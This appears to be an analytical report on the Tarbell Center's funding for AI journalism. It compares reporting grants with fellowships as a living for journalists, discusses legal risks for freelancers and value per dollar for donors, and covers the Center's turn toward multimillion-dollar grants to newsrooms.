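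The wording of Tarbell's priorities is less encouraging, because it does not obviously cover the influence of safety-aligned donors. For its institutional grants, Roush lists investigations into lobbying and campaign financing, and Abu-Fadel describes the targets as AI companies and the political groups aligned with them. A freelancer who pitched a story about a safety-aligned donor could not tell whether Tarbell had rejected it for being weak or merely inconvenient, and if Tarbell accepted it, readers might suspect that the story had gone easy on the donor. The freelancer would do better to find a funder with no connection to Coefficient Giving, even if that meant less money.

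It is less clear whether Tarbell would fund a pitch arguing that people exaggerate AI risk. Tarbell says it supports "fact-based reporting and diverse perspectives", and Crosson said that the new institutional fund would help it back a wider range of views. An opinion essay would be a poor fit for a reporting grant whatever its position. The pitch would be much stronger as an investigation of specific claims, such as whether a company's warnings about its own model match its test records, and who gained from the publicity. That would fit under the heading of accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, and it could interest even a judge who takes AI risk seriously. Before spending a week on the application, the freelancer could check Tarbell's list of funded stories for any that found a danger was smaller than people had claimed.

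## Grants compared with fellowships, as a living and as a use of money

A freelancer who has no objection to Tarbell's donors still has to work out whether a grant pays enough to live on. In an invented example, a freelancer wins $10,000 for a twelve-week investigation, spends $2,500 on travel and records, and earns a $1,500 fee from the outlet. That leaves $9,000, or $750 a week before tax, which is a little under $19 an hour for a 40-hour week. If the editor drops the story and pays no fee, the freelancer makes $625 a week.

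The same twelve weeks would pay very differently under other arrangements. The table assumes the same $2,500 of costs and $1,500 fee in every row except the last, where the newsroom pays the costs and the fellow earns a salary.

| Source of money | Left after costs | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's fee only | −$1,000 | −$83 |
| Fee and a grant for hard costs only | $1,500 | $125 |
| Fee and a $10,000 Tarbell grant | $9,000 | $750 |
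| Fee and a $20,000 Tarbell grant | $19,000 | $1,583 |
| Lowest Tarbell fellowship salary, 2027–28 | $17,308 | $1,442 |

With only the fee, the freelancer would lose $1,000 on the story. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Reporting Grants* would cover the costs but not pay for the freelancer's time, so the freelancer would earn only the fee. Over those twelve weeks, Tarbell's largest grant pays slightly more than its lowest fellowship salary, but the fellow then has another 40 weeks of paid work.

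Over a year, the fellowship pays far more than the grants. A freelancer who won one grant of the maximum $20,000 in each of two rounds a year, the number held in 2026, would receive $40,000 before costs. For 2027–28, the Tarbell Center offers fellows $75,000 to $120,000, depending on their experience and the cost of living in the host city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, get $115,000 to $135,000.

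Two twelve-week grants would leave the freelancer more than half the year for other work, so they could earn more than the $40,000. But few people can count on winning even one, because journalism grants can draw many applicants. One editor reviewed 1,334 applications in a recent round of media grants at the Greater Good Science Center, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *The questions every journalist should ask funders (but usually don’t)* (2026).

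Time spent on failed applications lowers the real rate of pay. Suppose each application takes a week and one in ten succeeds. The freelancer in the example would spend ten weeks applying and twelve reporting to make $9,000, or about $409 a week. Someone who can reuse a rejected pitch elsewhere would earn more per week.

### How the pay compares with other journalists' pay

The best recent figures for freelancers come from the United Kingdom. Sheffield Hallam University's *Half of UK freelance journalists offered less than 10p a word* (2025) reports that the total incomes of 401 freelance journalists surveyed clustered between £20,000 and £40,000 a year, while 15% earned less than £5,000. These totals include income from other kinds of work. Tobitt's *Half of UK freelance journalists report being offered less than 10p* (2025) says that only 29% of respondents lived on freelance journalism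 alone. Only 3.5% made £70,000 or more, according to Freelance Informer's *Freelance journalism rates frozen for 25 years*.

At $1.30 to the pound, £20,000 to £40,000 is $26,000 to $52,000. The $750 a week in the example would come to $39,000 over a full year, the middle of that range. A mid-sized Tarbell grant therefore seems to pay roughly an ordinary freelance income for the weeks it covers. That is much more than an investigation usually pays, but it leaves little to save for the gap before the next job.

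Ordinary incomes may be lower still. In an earlier British survey, CREATe (2024), a copyright research centre, reported a median income of £17,500 among heterosexual freelance journalists and £18,000 among LGBTQIA+ ones.

Fees vary widely. In the Sheffield Hallam survey, half of the respondents who gave their lowest offer put it below 10p a word, while 26% of those who gave their highest offer put it at £1 or more. A 3,000-word investigation would earn £300 at 10p a word and £3,000 at £1. At that length, the $1,500 fee in the example works out at 50 cents a word. The survey covered the lowest and highest offers, so it does not show what a typical commission pays.

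Fellows are more closely comparable to salaried reporters in the United States. The Reynolds Center's *Hiring, raises show strong demand for business journalists* (2026) gives a median of $85,278 for business reporters, correspondents and freelancers, and $69,333 for business journalists under 30. Reporters at national and global outlets had a median of $116,875, but they averaged 16 years' experience. The 235 respondents chose to answer an invitation, and business reporters earn more than most journalists. In a broader survey by the software company Muck Rack, covered by MediaPost, 54% of 897 mostly American journalists said they earned $70,000 or less.

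A Tarbell fellow on the lowest salary would therefore earn more than most of those journalists, and a senior fellow would earn about as much as an experienced reporter at a national outlet. The fellowship has become a well-paid but temporary job.

### Whom each route suits

According to the Reynolds Journalism Institute, funders generally use fellowships to develop reporters and grants to cover a project's hard costs. Tarbell's reporting grants also pay for the reporter's time, which makes them closer to a temporary wage than most grants are, but they don't come with training or colleagues.

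The grants suit a journalist who already has a record of similar work and a particular story in mind. That journalist can live anywhere, keep other clients, and choose the story and the outlet. In the Sheffield Hallam University survey, 59% of freelancers named flexibility as their top priority, while 18% named earning potential.

A fellowship suits someone who wants to become an AI reporter but does not yet have a story or contacts. Tarbell accepts subject-matter experts as well as journalists. The training runs remotely from June, includes graded assignments, and ends with a week-long summit. Tarbell pays for travel and accommodation for the summit. From September to May, the fellow works in a newsroom, where they have steady assignments and can consult an editor every day.

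In return, fellows give up most of their independence for a year. The Tarbell Center requires them to commit full time from the start of training and doesn't let them pursue a graduate degree during the fellowship. It rarely sponsors visas, so most fellows need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong. A reporter in Nairobi or São Paulo without that right would find a reporting grant much easier to use. So might a parent who can work only part of the week, or a freelancer who would lose regular clients by taking a year away.

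The timetable is slow too. Applications for 2027–28 closed on 22 November 2026, Tarbell will choose the fellows in late March, and their placements begin in September. A tip about an AI company could be out of date long before then.

There is some evidence that the fellowship helps journalists' careers, but almost none that the grants do. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says that by September 2025, 42% of full-time fellowship alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or had taken a Tarbell-funded 12-month extension at their host newsroom. Tarbell had made only 25 placements by then, so the 42% is probably about ten people or fewer.

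The figure also doesn't show how many would have found such jobs anyway. Tarbell and the host newsrooms both interview candidates, and people who pass both interviews would probably have done fairly well without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with unsuccessful finalists would be more useful.

Tarbell does not seem to have published a matching figure for grantees. It would be more useful to know whether they were still doing investigations two years later, and whether the funded story had brought them better-paid commissions. Employment would be the wrong measure for many of them, since staff reporters already have jobs and some freelancers do not want one.

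Freelance grantees also do not seem to have published accounts of what they earned from a Tarbell story after costs. Older evidence shows why they might want the money. In 2015 the Columbia Journalism Review reported on a survey of more than 250 freelancers by the nonprofit Project Word. Over the previous five years, 81% had abandoned worthwhile public-interest stories for lack of resources, at least 560 stories in all. The survey covered every subject and predates today's AI companies, so it is weak evidence of how many AI stories freelancers now abandon.

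### Legal cover

Freelancers who investigate a large AI company face legal risks as well as uncertain pay. The company's lawyers might send them a threatening letter, and one libel claim could cost far more than any reporting grant.

Whether the outlet would help depends on the contract. Freelance Informer found that some smaller publishers carry their own insurance for what they publish, but contracts vary widely, and one travel editor admitted to having nothing clear even on who owns the rights. Insurance for published work may not help if the threat arrives before publication, for instance when the reporter asks the company for comment. A freelancer with only a letter of interest is especially exposed then, because the outlet has not yet agreed to publish anything.

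The announcements of Tarbell's 2026 rounds do not mention legal help. But Roush reported that the money could go towards "any reporting cost", which might include insurance or a few hours with a media lawyer. A freelancer investigating a wealthy company could budget for either and see whether Tarbell objects. They could also ask the editor in writing whether the outlet's insurance covers freelancers, whether it applies before publication, and whether the contract would make the writer repay the outlet's legal costs.

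A fellow is probably safer, because the host newsroom's editors and lawyers work on the story from the start. But Tarbell pays the salary and the newsroom publishes the work, so a fellow should find out before starting which one would pay for a legal defence.

### What the same money buys

For a donor, the $350,000 that Tarbell planned for reporting grants in 2025 would have paid for either about 23 grants of $15,000 each or five fellows at that year's maximum stipend of $70,000.

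The 23 grants would pay for up to 23 investigations, perhaps in as many outlets. The five fellows would provide 45 months of newsroom reporting and finish the year knowing much more about AI. If each fellow published 50 stories during the placement, the fellowship would cost $1,400 per story, compared with $15,000 for the grants, and would look more than ten times better value.

That comparison is nearly worthless. Most of the 250 articles would be short news stories that took a day or two, while an investigation might take three months and uncover something nobody else had. The host newsrooms would have covered some of the same news without a fellow, and the $1,400 leaves out the cost of the training, the summit and the staff who run them.

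Cost per additional story is a better measure, though much harder to calculate. If a $15,000 grant has a one-in-three chance of producing an investigation that would not otherwise exist, the donor pays $45,000 on average for each one. The calculation for a fellow depends on what the newsroom would have done without them. A fellow adds much more at an outlet that would have had no AI reporter than at one that would have moved a staff writer to the subject. Part of the value may come years later, if the fellow stays on the beat.

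Tarbell uses story counts as targets. In a 2024 appeal, it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029, and by September 2025 it was aiming for 10,000 by 2030. If Tarbell made 40 of its largest reporting grants a year, as many as it hoped to afford in 2026, it would get 200 stories in five years, at one story per grant. It can therefore approach its target only through fellows and funded newsrooms, which publish far more often. If it took the target literally, it would have little reason to fund slow investigations.

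Fellows have also become more expensive. The maximum stipend was $50,000 in 2024 and $70,000 in 2025, and the top salary below senior level will be $120,000 in 2027–28. Over the same period, the largest reporting grant rose only from $15,000 to $20,000. At the new rates, $350,000 would pay for three to five fellows or 17 of the largest grants. Some of the increase in fellows' pay reflects a change in whom Tarbell hires, since the earlier stipends were for early-career journalists and the new range includes people with several years' experience.

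Even before those rises, Tarbell spent more on fellowships than on grants. Its 16 fellows in 2025 would have cost $1.12 million at the maximum stipend, nearly three times its stated grants budget of $400,000. Its plans for 2026, part of a request for another $6.4 million, would have narrowed the gap by doubling the grants budget while adding four fellows. Tarbell does not appear to have said how closely it followed those plans.

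### Three donors' judgements

The published opinions of Tarbell's value come mostly from people who care about AI safety, and are more about its journalists and the organisation as a whole than about its grants.

Marius Hobbhahn, the safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation, had the most direct experience. He wrote on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's page that its journalists were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the research and prepared their questions well. He stressed that by better articles he did not mean articles that "represent my opinion". This is good evidence that the training helps with technical subjects, though it comes from one person who dealt with several reporters. It is weaker evidence for the grants, which come with no training.

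Marcus Abramovitch gave $7,500 but worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective. Abramovitch admitted to having made few calculations, so the criticism is only an impression. The praise is not fully independent, because Abramovitch cited Hobbhahn's recommendation as a reason to give.

In his November 2025 review of the Tarbell Center, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether would-be AI reporters need fellowships. But he also thought that a small amount of money per person could "help people get on their feet", and would have been happy for Tarbell to receive much more funding. He rated its funding needs as high and his own confidence as medium. At $120,000, a fellowship is no longer a small amount per person, so his argument now fits a $10,000 grant better.

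None of the three compared what a dollar achieves when spent on fellows with what it achieves when spent on freelancers. A donor choosing between them would need evidence of what would have happened without the funding, which Tarbell has not published.

### The turn towards newsrooms

In October 2026 Tarbell announced its largest commitment, to give at least $10 million to news organisations, teams and series by the end of 2027. This is separate from its reporting grants and fellowships. Its 2025 plan had been a $500,000 pilot. Abu-Fadel said the new grants would usually be $50,000 to $500,000, with multimillion-dollar grants possible for selected projects.

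The first two grants went to projects connected with NPR, the American public radio network. Tani reported that "Machine Gods", a video podcast from Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000, and that NPR's "Power and Influence" desk received $250,000 to expand its coverage of AI, politics and money. According to Roush, the podcast was to appear twice a week and be free to the public. The podcast's grant alone would have paid for 24 reporting grants at the $20,000 ceiling. The two grants total $730,000, almost as much as Tarbell had hoped to give individual journalists in all of 2026.

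Crosson explained the change by saying that "having resources at newsrooms is an important part of ensuring strong coverage". This is a good argument, because a freelance investigation still needs an editor with time for it and a lawyer to read it, and a grant to the freelancer provides neither. A permanent AI desk can also follow a story for years. But a newsroom can use an outside grant for work it would have done anyway and spend its own money elsewhere, which is harder for a donor to detect than a freelancer's failure to produce a story.

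The size of this change depends on how much Tarbell gave before. The $400,000 that Abu-Fadel reported for the previous four years is too low if it includes fellowships, but it might be roughly right for reporting grants alone, because 25 projects at $15,000 each would have cost $375,000. In that case, the $400,000 a year that Tarbell mentioned in its 2025 appeal to donors may have been a budget it had not yet fully spent. Elsewhere in the same appeal, Tarbell put its planned grant spending for 2025 at $350,000, so its own figures do not quite agree. Its tax filings should help to show how much it gave.

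Freelancers' share of Tarbell's grant money will almost certainly shrink. Spending $10 million between October 2026 and December 2027 would mean about $8 million a year. If Tarbell also gave $800,000 a year in reporting grants, individual journalists would receive about 9% of the total, and some of that would go to staff reporters. This could happen without any cut to the reporting grants, and Tarbell does not appear to have announced one.

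Some of the institutional money could still reach freelancers through commissions. One magazine in the British research bought 80% of its writing from outside, according to Freelance Informer, and a Tarbell grant to an outlet like that could pay for a lot of freelance work. A podcast with two well-known hosts seems less likely to need freelance work. The most useful grants for freelancers would give an outlet an editor who covers AI and a budget for outside investigations, because that editor could offer both a commission and a proper fee.
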